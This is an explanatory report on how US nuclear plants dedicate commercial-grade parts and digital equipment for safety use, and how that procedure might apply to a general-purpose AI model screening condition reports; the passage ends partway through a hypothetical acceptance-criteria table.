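# Nuclear Commercial-Grade Dedication as a Template for Using General-Purpose AI in Safety-Critical Systems

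## How nuclear plants qualify an off-the-shelf part for safety use

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are commercial products that their makers train for many uses, not for a particular safety function. US nuclear plants use a procedure called commercial-grade dedication to accept ordinary commercial products for safety roles. The question is how far that procedure could work for a general-purpose AI model.

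The parts that plants dedicate for safety-related use are usually ordinary ones, such as relays, fuses, gaskets and bearings. Under US nuclear regulation, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep the reactor coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down safely, or to prevent or limit radioactive releases in an accident. Appendix B of 10 CFR Part 50 (Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets the quality assurance requirements for designing and making such equipment. It dates from 1970 and has eighteen criteria, including design control, purchasing, corrective action and audits. Most of them concern how an organisation works rather than the physical part.

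A companion regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, covers defect reporting and defines most of the terms used in dedication. A basic component is an item or service on which a safety function depends. A supplier can design and make one under an Appendix B programme, or an organisation can buy a commercial-grade item and dedicate it. Dedication is the acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. Once dedicated, the item counts as a basic component, legally equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The dedicating entity, which can be the plant operator, the manufacturer or a third party, carries out the dedication and is responsible for it.

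### Why plants started dedicating parts

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research body, wrote the industry's main guidance on dedication. According to its *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Items in Nuclear Safety-Related Applications* (2014), dedication began as a way to accept items from suppliers who had abandoned their nuclear quality programmes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, described the same shift in a letter to every reactor operator, *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* (1991; Generic Letter 91-05). Around 1980, plants bought major assemblies from approved vendors with Appendix B quality programmes. By 1991 there were fewer such vendors, and plants were increasingly buying commercial replacement parts and dedicating them themselves. The NRC did not explain why the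 vendors left, but money is a likely reason. US utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and a relay maker with a handful of nuclear customers had little to gain from keeping up the procedures and audits.

Fraudulent parts turned up at about the same time. In 1988 the NRC warned plants about pipe flanges and fittings with false material certificates, and about used circuit breakers that resellers had refurbished and sold as new. In March 1989 it issued Generic Letter 89-02, *Actions to Improve the Detection of Counterfeit and Fraudulently Marketed Products*, where it first used the term "critical characteristics" and conditionally endorsed EPRI's original dedication guideline, NP-5652 of 1988. So almost from the start, dedication had to replace the assurance that a nuclear quality programme used to give and also catch parts that did not match their labels.

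### What counts as a commercial-grade item

For power plants, Part 21 defines a commercial-grade item as a piece of equipment, or a part that affects the equipment's safety function, whose maker did not produce it as a basic component. The definition excludes items that need checks during design and manufacture to catch and correct defects. In other words, an item is excluded if "one or more critical characteristics of the item cannot be verified". Critical characteristics are the important design, material and performance characteristics that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function.

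For power plants, almost anything made outside a nuclear programme now meets the first half of the definition. Until 1995 an item also had to be free of requirements unique to nuclear plants, used elsewhere, and available to order from the manufacturer's published description, such as a catalogue. Part 21 still applies that older test to other nuclear facilities. The exclusion narrows the definition, and an AI model's eligibility depends on it too.

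Taken literally, the exclusion rules out any item that needs inspection during manufacture. But the same regulation's definition of dedication allows the dedicating entity to witness work at the manufacturer's facility, at agreed stopping points called hold points. A workable reading is that the parenthesis governs, so an item is eligible if the dedicating entity can verify the hidden characteristic at the factory. If nobody outside the manufacturer can verify it at any stage, the plant must buy the item as a basic component or do without.

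### From safety function to acceptance

Dedication starts only after the design has been completed and accepted, a precondition EPRI set in its 2014 revision, because dedication can show that the delivered part is the one the designer chose but not that the choice was good. Dedication uses the results of equipment qualification but is a separate process. Qualification demonstrates through testing, for instance on a shake table, that a design can survive an earthquake or an accident environment. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), or Regulatory Guide 1.164, repeats EPRI's warning that using one process for both purposes can leave equipment inadequately qualified or subject to unnecessary acceptance requirements.

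The technical evaluation comes first. An engineer writes down the item's safety function, which is what it must do at its particular place in the plant during the worst event for which the plant relies on it. The catalogue description isn't enough, because the same relay may drive an indicator lamp in one cabinet and start an emergency pump in another. The engineer then lists the ways the item could fail to perform that function and, for each one, identifies the properties that would make the failure unlikely if verified. These are the critical characteristics. The NRC wrote in 1991 that there is no minimum or maximum number of them and that they can vary from one application to the next. Part numbers and nameplate data are not necessarily critical characteristics, but EPRI wants receiving staff to check them every time.

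Each critical characteristic then needs an acceptance criterion, normally a value with a tolerance. The value has to come from what the design needs. Whatever the supplier happens to achieve is beside the point. Only after that does the dedicating entity choose how to verify the characteristic, and NP-5652 offered four acceptance methods, which the 2014 revision keeps:

- Special tests and inspections. The dedicating entity measures the item itself, usually after delivery.
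- Commercial-grade survey. It visits the supplier and checks that the supplier's own commercial controls really govern the critical characteristics of this item. A general quality certificate on the wall doesn't answer that question.
- Source verification. Its inspector watches the manufacture or testing of the actual items on order. The evidence covers only those items.
- Performance record. It relies on how the item, and its supplier, have done in the past.

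The four acceptance methods do not carry equal weight. Part 21 relies mainly on inspections, tests or analyses that the purchaser or a third party performs after delivery, "supplemented as necessary" by the other three. In Generic Letter 89-02, the NRC set conditions on two of these, supplier surveys and performance records. A plant should not accept items on the basis of a survey if the supplier has not documented its quality controls or does not follow them effectively. If the plant buys through a distributor, the survey must also cover the manufacturer and confirm adequate controls at both. A performance record can stand alone only if the history is industry-wide and directly applicable to the critical characteristics and the intended safety use, and an audit has confirmed that the manufacturer controls changes in design, process and material. Without the audit, the plant would not know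 whether the next batch is the same product as the items in the record.

The last step is to compile a record that an auditor should be able to follow from the safety function to the serial number, through the evaluation, the acceptance plan, the measurements and the handling of anything that failed. Under Part 21, the process is complete when the dedicating entity designates the item for use as a basic component.

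### A relay, worked through

Suppose a plant needs 40 control relays. When the protection system sends a signal, each relay closes a contact that starts an emergency cooling-water pump. The manufacturer sells the relay to factories and lift builders and has no Appendix B programme. The values below are illustrative.

The relay's coil runs from a 125-volt battery supply, which can sag to 105 V after the plant loses outside power. The relay must still close ("pick up") at 105 V in a cabinet that can reach 55 °C. It sits de-energised until the signal comes, so its coil will be at cabinet temperature. The test bench is at 20 °C, so the acceptance limit there has to be lower than 105 V. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, which makes the coil's resistance about 1.14 times as high at 55 °C as at 20 °C. Pick-up depends on current, so the voltage needed rises by the same factor.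 A relay that picks up at 95 V on the bench needs about 108 V in the hot cabinet, so the pump would not start if the supply had sagged to 105 V. The bench limit is therefore 105 ÷ 1.14, or about 92 V, minus 2 V for measurement error, which gives 90 V.

| Critical characteristic | Failure it guards against | Acceptance criterion | Acceptance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up voltage | No start on a weak battery | At most 90 V DC at 20 °C | Test of all 40 |
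| Closing time at 92 V | Pump starts too late | At most 80 ms | Test of all 40 |
| Coil resistance | Wrong coil, or shorted turns | 2,000 Ω ± 10% at 20 °C | Test of all 40 |
| Contact resistance | Contact fails to pass the starter current | At most 100 mΩ | Test of all 40 |
| Insulation resistance, coil to contacts | Fault spreads between circuits | At least 100 MΩ at 500 V DC | Test of all 40 |
| Contact spring alloy and thickness | Contacts chatter in an earthquake | Alloy as on the drawing; 0.30 ± 0.02 mm | Survey of the manufacturer, plus dismantling of three relays |

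The spring is hard to check because measuring it ruins the relay. The plant knows that this relay design survives an earthquake because a laboratory tested a sample on a shake table, but that result applies to the 40 new relays only if they have the same spring. If four of the 40 have a wrong spring, dismantling a random sample of three misses all four about 72% of the time (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38). The sample is therefore useful only if the whole lot is uniform, which depends on how the factory made it. The survey has to establish how the manufacturer buys spring stock, separates batches and approves substitutions. If the manufacturer refuses the visit or has no written controls to show, the plant can try to place an inspector at the production run or look for another relay.

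### What inspectors found, and the guidance since

Plants dedicated parts badly at first. Between 1986 and 1989, NRC teams inspected purchasing and dedication at 13 licensees and found violations at all but one. They recorded eight violations at Severity Level III and three at the less severe Level IV, and at one other plant they treated a group of violations as a single Level III problem. They also found equipment of indeterminate quality already installed.

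Some failures were omissions. Plants had not identified how they would verify the critical characteristics or what result would count as a pass, and they accepted certificates of conformance from vendors nobody had checked. Other failures reveal more about the method's weaknesses. Plants tested items only under normal operating conditions, which for the relay above would mean a bench test at 125 V and room temperature. They did not recognise that some items, such as those that depend on welding or heat treatment, cannot be fully dedicated once they arrive on site because the necessary test would destroy them. They also treated a replacement as identical to the old part because the part number matched, although commercial manufacturers change designs, materials and processes without changing the number.

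The NRC considers a replacement like-for-like only if it is identical to the original, for example because the plant bought both from the same vendor at the same time, or because the plant can verify that the design, materials and manufacturing process have not changed since the original purchase. The plant does not have to repeat the analysis of safety function and critical characteristics for an identical item. If the item differs in any way, it is only similar, and an engineer must evaluate whether the difference could affect the safety function.

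The NRC paused its routine inspections in this area from March 1990 to late summer 1991 so that the industry could catch up. It did not ask plants to review all past purchases, which was practical but presumably left some of the doubtful parts in place until a failure or a later purchase drew attention to them.

EPRI's 2014 guideline (report 3002002982) is the current industry text and replaces both NP-5652 and a 1994 supplement. Besides the precondition of a finished design, it makes two main changes. It recommends failure modes and effects analysis where design information is incomplete, and it shifts attention from characteristics that are "identifiable and measurable" to those the safety function needs. The second change matters because the easiest properties to measure are often not the ones that fail.

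In Regulatory Guide 1.164, the NRC accepted the 2014 guideline as an adequate basis for dedication, with two exceptions or clarifications. The endorsement does not cover two EPRI guides on earthquake evaluation that the guideline cites. Of the six EPRI documents the guideline lists for digital devices, the NRC had reviewed and endorsed only two, and those two are the regulatory basis for dedicating software. Regulatory guides are voluntary, so a plant may use another method if it can show that the method meets the regulations.

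### Who reports a defect, and by when

Part 21 exempts suppliers of commercial-grade items from reporting defects in those items to the NRC. The duty begins with dedication, when the dedicating entity becomes responsible for evaluating deviations, reporting defects and keeping auditable records. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents. It becomes a reportable defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard.

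The clock starts at discovery, meaning the completion of the first document that identifies the deviation. From then on:

- The dedicating entity has 60 days to evaluate the deviation. If it cannot finish, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days.
- Within five working days of completing an evaluation that finds a reportable defect, staff must inform a director or responsible officer.
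- The NRC must receive a first notification within two days after that person gets the information, and a written report within 30 days.

An organisation that uses every allowance can therefore take about 69 days to notify the NRC of a confirmed defect, and about 97 to submit the written report. A supplier of basic components that determines it cannot evaluate the deviation must tell its purchasers within five working days. Third-party dedicators can easily find themselves in this position, because the firm that dedicated the relays may not know which of them start pumps and which light lamps.

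Part 21 does not require the relay manufacturer to tell anyone if it discovers that it shipped a bad batch of springs. The dedicating entity finds out only if its contract requires the manufacturer to report such defects, or if it happens to check.

### The proposed Appendix T

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T to Part 50, as part of a broader proposal titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC reports complaints that Appendix B has barely changed since 1970, does not explicitly address digital systems, and is unfamiliar to many non-nuclear suppliers. Appendix T would draw on ISO 19443, the nuclear supply-chain version of the general quality standard ISO 9001. It would have eleven criteria, plus requirements for software, and would let applicants scale their effort to the safety significance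 of the equipment.

Few plants could use Appendix T at first. It is open only to applicants for construction permits, operating licences and combined licences, and only for an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, one that repeats a design already built and operated. The new plant may not differ from the reference plant in ways that change the classification, design, or methods of manufacture, construction and operation of its equipment. The application must also include the procedures for carrying out Appendix T. Existing plants, which buy the replacement parts that gave rise to dedication, would stay with Appendix B.

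The change could be large for suppliers to eligible plants. The NRC expects that it may no longer need to oversee them directly, because it will already have verified the designs and manufacturing methods at the first plant. The applicant would still have to evaluate its suppliers, verify what it buys and run acceptance tests. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC independent technical advice, judged Appendix T adequate in place of Appendix B for these plants in its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee suggested reconsidering the nth-of-a-kind limit, since a supplier that serves both first and later plants might otherwise have to run several quality programmes at once. It also noted that the software requirement for digital control systems covers only safety functions under design-basis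 conditions, the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, so it would not apply to digital equipment that provides a further layer of defence.

It is unclear what would happen to dedication. The preamble's explanation of Appendix T does not mention it, and Part 21 is not among the regulations that the NRC proposes to amend. Yet under Part 21, basic components can come only from Appendix B programmes or dedication, and dedication must itself follow Appendix B. Under a literal reading, a relay made under an Appendix T programme would come from neither source. The NRC should probably close this gap with a short conforming amendment.

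The rule does not appear to be final, since no news of a final Appendix T had surfaced by early December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, listed planned dates of 23 February 2026 for the proposal and 23 November 2026 for the final version, but the proposal reached the Federal Register only on 16 July. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reported on the first major reactor rule to become final under the executive order behind this overhaul, which was a different rule. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected final rules to keep appearing until well into 2027, according to *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). Anyone whose purchase depends on Appendix T can check docket NRC-2025-0975 before buying.

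## How dedication was extended to software and digital equipment

Dismantling more relays can reveal a bad spring because relays vary from batch to batch. Every copy of a given software version is identical, however, so testing 40 copies reveals no more than testing one. Software also doesn't wear out, so if it fails, the fault was usually in the design from the start, and every other copy has it too.

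Plants install safety equipment in two or more separate channels, or trains, so that the safety function survives if one fails, but a fault shared by the trains can disable them all. Suppose each of two trains fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both trains fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each train's failures come from a shared fault, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. Under the policy in the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, applicants with new reactor designs must analyse such failures in their digital controls and assess whether the design has enough diversity, meaning backups that work differently.

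### Beaver Valley 2: one weakness in both trains

An NRC (1993) inspection report describes a common-cause failure in dedicated digital equipment at Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. When the plant loses normal power, its emergency diesel generators start, and a load sequencer connects pumps and other equipment to them in timed steps over a minute to avoid overloading the diesels. Each of the two trains has its own sequencer, with eight timer relays of the same model.

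The original electromechanical timers did not repeat their settings accurately enough. In November 1990 the operator, Duquesne Light, replaced them with microprocessor-based timers bought as commercial-grade items. Wyle Laboratories evaluated the new timers for temperature, pressure, humidity, radiation, ageing and earthquakes, and the sequencers passed their tests after installation.

By April 1992, three of the eight timers in each train had failed. The plant had followed the manufacturer's recommendation to keep some clock circuits energised all the time, and a resistor had overheated. Wyle had evaluated the timers with power on only while the sequencer was running. The plant changed the wiring, and the sequencers passed again.

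On 4 November 1993 one sequencer failed to load the emergency cooling equipment during a routine test. Bench tests found no cause, so staff replaced two suspect relays, and the sequencer passed a repeat test the next day. On 6 November the other sequencer failed, this time with diagnostic instruments attached. Half a second after the accident signal, a timer opened a contact, as designed, to switch off an auxiliary relay. The sudden change of current in the relay's coil produced a spike of more than 1,100 V, which arced across the contact and disturbed the timer's microprocessor. About 30 milliseconds later the contact closed again and locked out the sequencer.

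The weakness had apparently been in both trains since 1990. The sequencers would have worked in an accident alone or a power loss alone, but if both had happened together, emergency core cooling might not have started automatically. The inspectors concluded that manual action might not have met the cooling criteria in some accidents.

The dedication lacked evidence about electromagnetic interference. The plant's own qualification standard, IEEE 323-1974, required this evidence, but the purchase specification left the requirement out. Engineers found no warning in the timer's data sheet about voltage spikes and assumed that spikes would not be a problem, although the auxiliary relay's data sheet explained how to protect electronic circuits from them. Passing a functional test was also weak evidence, because the failure occurred in only about 35% of later tests inside the plant. A single repeat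 test therefore had roughly a two-in-three chance of passing with the fault still present. After the plant fitted diodes to suppress the spikes, about 200 tests produced no failures.

The plant needed to describe the electrical conditions at this point in the circuit and test the timer under them. A code review might well have missed the failure, which the inspectors did not trace to a programming error.

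The inspectors did accept the dedication of the diodes used in the repair, finding that the plant had chosen appropriate critical characteristics and supported them with calculations. But the diodes delayed the relays' release by about 70 milliseconds rather than the expected 20, and in the next functional test a feedwater pump started at the first step instead of the fourth. The diodes were suitable, but the plant had not worked out how the delay would affect the pump's starting circuit.

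The NRC planned a $50,000 civil penalty for inadequate design control, according to its *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1994). In March 1994, it issued Information Notice 94-20, *Common-cause failures due to inadequate design control and dedication*.

### Dependability characteristics

EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (TR-106439, 1996) keeps the existing procedure but adds dependability as a category of critical characteristics. This category covers properties, such as quality of development or handling of faults, that testing the finished product cannot fully verify. Dedicating entities had previously left these properties to the supplier's quality programme and the survey plan. Because the guideline treats them as critical characteristics, the dedicating entity has to verify each one and record how.

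| Kind | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Dimensions, mounting, model number, software revision | Inspection and measurement |
| Performance | Accuracy, response time, behaviour on loss of power, functions the device must never perform | Tests and design review, supported by failure analysis and operating history |
| Dependability | Built-in quality, fault handling, control of versions, reporting of problems | Survey of the developer and operating history, weighed together with tests and design review |

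No single acceptance method is enough for digital equipment, and many devices need tests, a survey and a performance record together. Source verification is less useful for software than for hardware because an inspector cannot watch the development of software that already exists. The inspector can still watch a factory assemble circuit boards, or a developer change the software for a particular order.

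The survey team has to use records and interviews to reconstruct how the software was developed. The team can trace a requirement through the design and code to the test that checked it, and ask whether the reviewers were independent of the programmers. It also examines the product to determine whether the program executes in a predictable order, what the device does with invalid inputs, and whether unused features could interfere with the safety function. EPRI recommends including specialists who understand the software and the plant system, because a quality auditor may not recognise a bad design.

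Operating history must be documented, sufficient in units and years, successful, and relevant to the planned use. Relevance is probably the hardest to show, since it depends on similar software versions, settings, functions and surroundings. For example, ten thousand controllers using one feature in a dairy provide poor evidence that a different feature will work in a reactor.

These characteristics don't have tolerances like the relay's 90 V limit. EPRI allows a dedicating entity to accept a product whose development lacked some formal steps or documents if the other evidence is good enough. That leaves considerable room for judgement, so the record must let a comparably qualified person reach the same conclusion. Extra testing and paperwork can confirm a product's quality but can't improve it, and EPRI warns that a plant may be unable to dedicate a seriously flawed product no matter how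 much it spends.

Developers can also refuse to take part. Nuclear plants are a small part of most commercial vendors' markets, so EPRI suggests paying vendors for their time, signing confidentiality agreements, and asking early whether they will accept a survey and report problems. If a developer refuses and neither testing nor operating history can fill the gap, the product would seem to fall under Part 21's exclusion for items whose critical characteristics cannot be verified.

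### When testing is nearly enough

In EPRI's simplest illustrative example, a plant successfully dedicates a commercial digital indicator to replace an analogue meter in the control room. The indicator displays one variable from a fixed 4–20 milliamp input and has no software settings. Thousands of these indicators have run for several years in chemical, pharmaceutical and other plants. The current model has been in service for about a year and differs from the previous one only in its faceplate.

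The plant buys three indicators and tests the accuracy, range and response time of each. It also checks that an operator looking at the display could detect a lost signal, a power failure or an out-of-range input. A laboratory tests how one indicator or a small sample responds to interference, earthquakes and temperature, and the plant inspects all the indicators to confirm that they match the ones the laboratory tested. The plant doesn't survey the manufacturer.

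The plant can skip the survey because the indicator is limited. It has one input and one function, so testing can cover nearly everything it does, and all its operating history is relevant. It doesn't start or stop equipment, and operators can read or infer the variable from other instruments. Few of these conditions hold for a programmable controller, and the dedication effort in EPRI's examples grows with the device's complexity and safety significance.

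### New versions and new uses

A dedication covers a particular version in a particular use. Because the plant in the indicator example knows little about how the manufacturer controls versions, it records the software revision of the units it tested. If a later delivery has a different revision, the plant does a new evaluation.

For more complex equipment, EPRI advises plants to require notice of changes and a written description of each one. The plant evaluates the change against the criteria of the original dedication and may have to repeat some tests. It should also make sure that a vendor doing repairs on site does not automatically install a new revision. A plant can decline an update, but when the next one arrives, it has to consider the combined effect of all the changes it skipped. If it falls too far behind, the vendor may no longer know or support the installed version.

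Using the same product elsewhere in the plant requires another check, since the critical characteristics may differ there. Widespread use can weaken the plant's defences even if each dedication is sound, because the main system and its backup may rely on the same device.

### Programs that engineers use for design

Engineers also use commercial software to design and analyse safety-related equipment, for example to calculate whether a pipe will survive an earthquake. An error in such a program can affect every pipe support that engineers size with it, even though the program doesn't operate anything in the plant. EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs* (2013) covers this software. The NRC endorsed this guideline, a revision of 2012 report number 1025243, in Regulatory Guide 1.231.

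An engineer can check a design program against hand calculations, problems with known answers or another program before anyone builds the support, whereas a load sequencer has to be right within seconds. These checks are useful only if the test problems resemble the real ones, because a program that handles straight pipes correctly may still be wrong about bends. The plant also relies less on the program if someone independently checks each result than if the results go straight into the design.

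### Certificates in place of supplier surveys

Supplier surveys are expensive, and several plants may ask the same manufacturer similar questions. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, proposed using existing safety certificates instead. Its guidance, NEI 17-06, relies on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of tolerable failure probabilities:

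| Level | Function needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These numbers apply to a complete safety function, including the sensor, the logic and the valve or pump. A controller with a SIL 3 certificate is certified as suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but a system containing it does not necessarily reach SIL 3. The calculated probabilities cover only random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. The certificate is therefore evidence of how carefully the manufacturer developed the software,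 which a survey also investigates.

Under NEI 17-06, the dedicating entity relies on a chain of organisations, which NEI (2021) described to the NRC. An accreditation body assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. The certifier then evaluates the manufacturer's equipment against IEC 61508. NEI (2020) compared this arrangement with the one for calibration laboratories, whose accreditation the NRC already accepted.

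Under the proposal, as the NRC (2021) summarised it, the certificate can replace the survey for dependability characteristics. The dedicating entity still has to define the safety function, analyse failures in its own plant, verify the physical and performance characteristics, and report defects. At Beaver Valley, a certificate for the timers might have included interference tests, but the plant would still have needed to compare the tested levels with the spikes in its own circuit.

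NRC staff were initially unsure that the chain was equivalent to a survey. They asked how checks under ISO/IEC 17065 compared with the controls a survey verifies, and what periodic oversight the chain would include. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.250 (*RG 1.250*, 2022) endorses a revised NEI 17-06 with clarifications. The NRC also accepts the method in EPRI's 1996 guideline, so plants can still choose a survey.

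The industry's main evidence for the certificates is operating experience. In a separate draft, NEI (2021) cited an EPRI review of platforms with software designed to SIL 3, which found no common-cause software failures in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation. This is a strong record for normal service but weaker evidence of how a particular platform would perform in a rare accident, because the total combines several platforms and routine operation may never produce the conditions of such an accident.

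*Safety Integrity Level (SIL) and Commercial Grade Dedication (CGD) perspectives* (Sohn, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes product certification from dedication, which has to consider the safety of the whole plant through installation, operation and maintenance. Regulators also differ in how far they rely on certificates. *Software certification in nuclear I&C components* (2022), from the Swedish energy research organisation Energiforsk, notes that the use of certificates in safety applications varies between countries, so a certificate that replaces a survey in the United States may not do so elsewhere.

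## Defining what an AI model must do before it can be accepted

A survey or certificate shows how carefully a developer worked, but the plant still has to define what it needs the product to do. This is difficult when the product produces output for almost any task involving text.

Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory have come closest to proposing dedication for AI, in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (2021). They studied models that use a camera to read analogue gauges or detect fire in a room. Assuming the worst case, in which the system replaces safety-related equipment, they concluded that the plant would have to dedicate every third-party component, including the camera, the computer and the model. Like EPRI, they would accept other evidence to make up for gaps in the developer's process. They did not intend the work as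 guidance, and they judged eligibility by the older three-part test for commercial-grade items, which lacks the exclusion for characteristics that nobody can verify.

No published proposal to dedicate a general-purpose model had been found by December 2026, so the worked case below is reconstructed from the nuclear rules.

### What regulators have said

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to check whether NRC rules could accommodate AI. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The results were published in October 2024, and the NRC summarises them as showing that the framework is "generally sufficient". The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it judged the guides on developing, controlling and procuring safety-related software to be as adequate for AI as for other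 software, but thought they might need complementary guidance.

That finding offers limited reassurance, because a guide can correctly tell a plant to identify critical characteristics without helping it work out what they are for a language model. Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that an NRC working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps and preferred new guidance documents to either new regulations or no change. Dennis, an NRC data scientist, also acknowledged that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. Later guidance may appear under either "AI" or "Super Intelligence", because the agency is replacing the first term with the second under an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

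*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) sets out joint principles from the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators. The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. If people can check the output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety, the regulators want a robust process for checking it. Systems that help maintain safety equipment are one example. The regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology, and they accept that some failures would be so serious that a plant could hardly justify using AI at all.

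They also warn about uses that look harmless. For instance, an AI system might recommend less maintenance on the turbine, which isn't safety equipment. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor will too, placing more demands on its protection systems.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, is more sceptical. Adelard finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and that their decisions are opaque, which makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. It also considers it infeasible in most cases to justify models that keep learning in service, because someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe.

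### How US plants use AI now

In 2023, US plants used AI only for work that was not safety-related, according to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023). Use has since spread quickly. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for plant staff developed with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). NIVA's answers cite plant and industry records so that staff can check them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and most had accepted (quoted in Slashdot, *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026).

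Some plants also use machine learning on condition reports, the short notes that staff write when they find something wrong, from a leaking valve to a missing label. An engineer normally reviews each report to see whether equipment has lost a function important to safety. In *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants*, the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes describes this review as slow and costly, and uses machine learning to classify the reports.

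It isn't clear when such a program becomes a safety matter. In 2022 Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which sells AI to nuclear plants, told the NRC that one could theoretically argue that even a search algorithm or corrective-action software "could affect safety". The agency replied in its *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* that it could not yet say which applications might need approval. While an engineer still reads every report, a plant can reasonably treat the program as an aid and use it without dedicating it. That becomes harder to defend once nobody reads the reports the program doesn't flag.

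### A hypothetical case: reading condition reports

Suppose a plant's staff write 10,000 condition reports a year. The plant wants a language model to read them all and flag those describing conditions that may affect safety-related equipment. Engineers would read only the flagged reports, and the rest would go to the routine maintenance queue. The model runs on the plant's own computers, and its weights (the numbers set by training) are fixed. The plant treats the task as safety-related. Running the model on an office computer would not rule out dedication, since EPRI already has a guideline for dedicating programs that are not installed in plant systems. The case and all its figures are hypothetical.

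The engineer starts by defining the model's function. The model must check every condition report as staff actually write it. If the condition could stop safety-related equipment from performing its safety function, the model must flag the report within ten minutes and quote the words that led to the flag. It does not decide whether the equipment can stay in service.

Just as the relay had to work in a hot cabinet on a weak battery, the model has to handle a report typed at the end of a night shift during a refuelling outage, full of abbreviations, with the wrong equipment number and the writer's opinion that there is "no safety impact". If the model gives too much weight to that opinion, it will miss the reports in which the writer was mistaken.

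A missed report is the most dangerous failure because nothing draws attention to it. A false alarm mostly wastes time, though engineers who see too many may start to skim. For fire detection, Al Rashdan and colleagues likewise expect measures based on missed fires to be more useful than overall accuracy.

An engineer may dismiss a correct flag if the reason given for it is invented. Suppose a technician reports oil under a cooling-water pump. The model flags the report, but the explanation it outputs is that the pump has tripped. The engineer sees that the pump is running and closes the flag, and the bearing keeps losing oil.

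A model can also miss several related reports for the same reason. If the same type of relay is deteriorating in both trains, two technicians may describe it in similar words, and a model that misses one report is then likely to miss the other. This would be a common-cause failure like the one at Beaver Valley. If every site uses the same model, the same wording can cause it to miss reports at all of them, and no engineer at another plant will have read a similar report and raised the alarm.

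### Setting the limits

As with the relay, the plant's needs must determine the limit on missed reports. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 reports each year describe a condition that may affect safety-related equipment, and that in 20 of these the equipment has lost its safety function. If the model misses one of the 20, the fault remains until the equipment's next quarterly test, on average about 45 days later. The plant's risk analysts allow the model to add at most ten days of undetected outage a year, totaled across all safety-related equipment. The model can therefore miss about 0.22 failures a year (10 ÷ 45). Out of 20 failures, that is a miss rate of about 1.1%, which the plant rounds down to 1%.

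The 1% miss rate must apply to those 20 reports. A model that misses 1% of the wider group of 400 misses four reports a year. If all four are among the 20, the plant has about 180 days of unnoticed outage instead of ten. This could easily happen, because a subtle loss of function is harder to recognise than a broken pump.

| Critical characteristic | Failure it guards against | Acceptance criterion |
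|---|---|---|
| Version of weights, instructions, settings and supporting software | Unnoticed change in behaviour | Identical to the tested version; same result when the same report is run again |
| Missed losses of safety function | Missed report; blind spot shared by all sites | At most 1% overall and 3% for any equipment type |
| False flags | Engineers overloaded or inattentive | At most 10% of reports that need no flag |
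| Support for the stated reason | Invented reason | Every quotation matches the report; the quoted words support the reason in at least 98% of flags |
| Response to unusable input | Missed report | Every blank, cut-off or unreadable report goes to an engineer, as do all reports if the model stops working |
| Quality of development and fault reporting | Hidden weakness; fault known elsewhere | Developer can show how it trained and tested the model, and agrees to report faults and changes |

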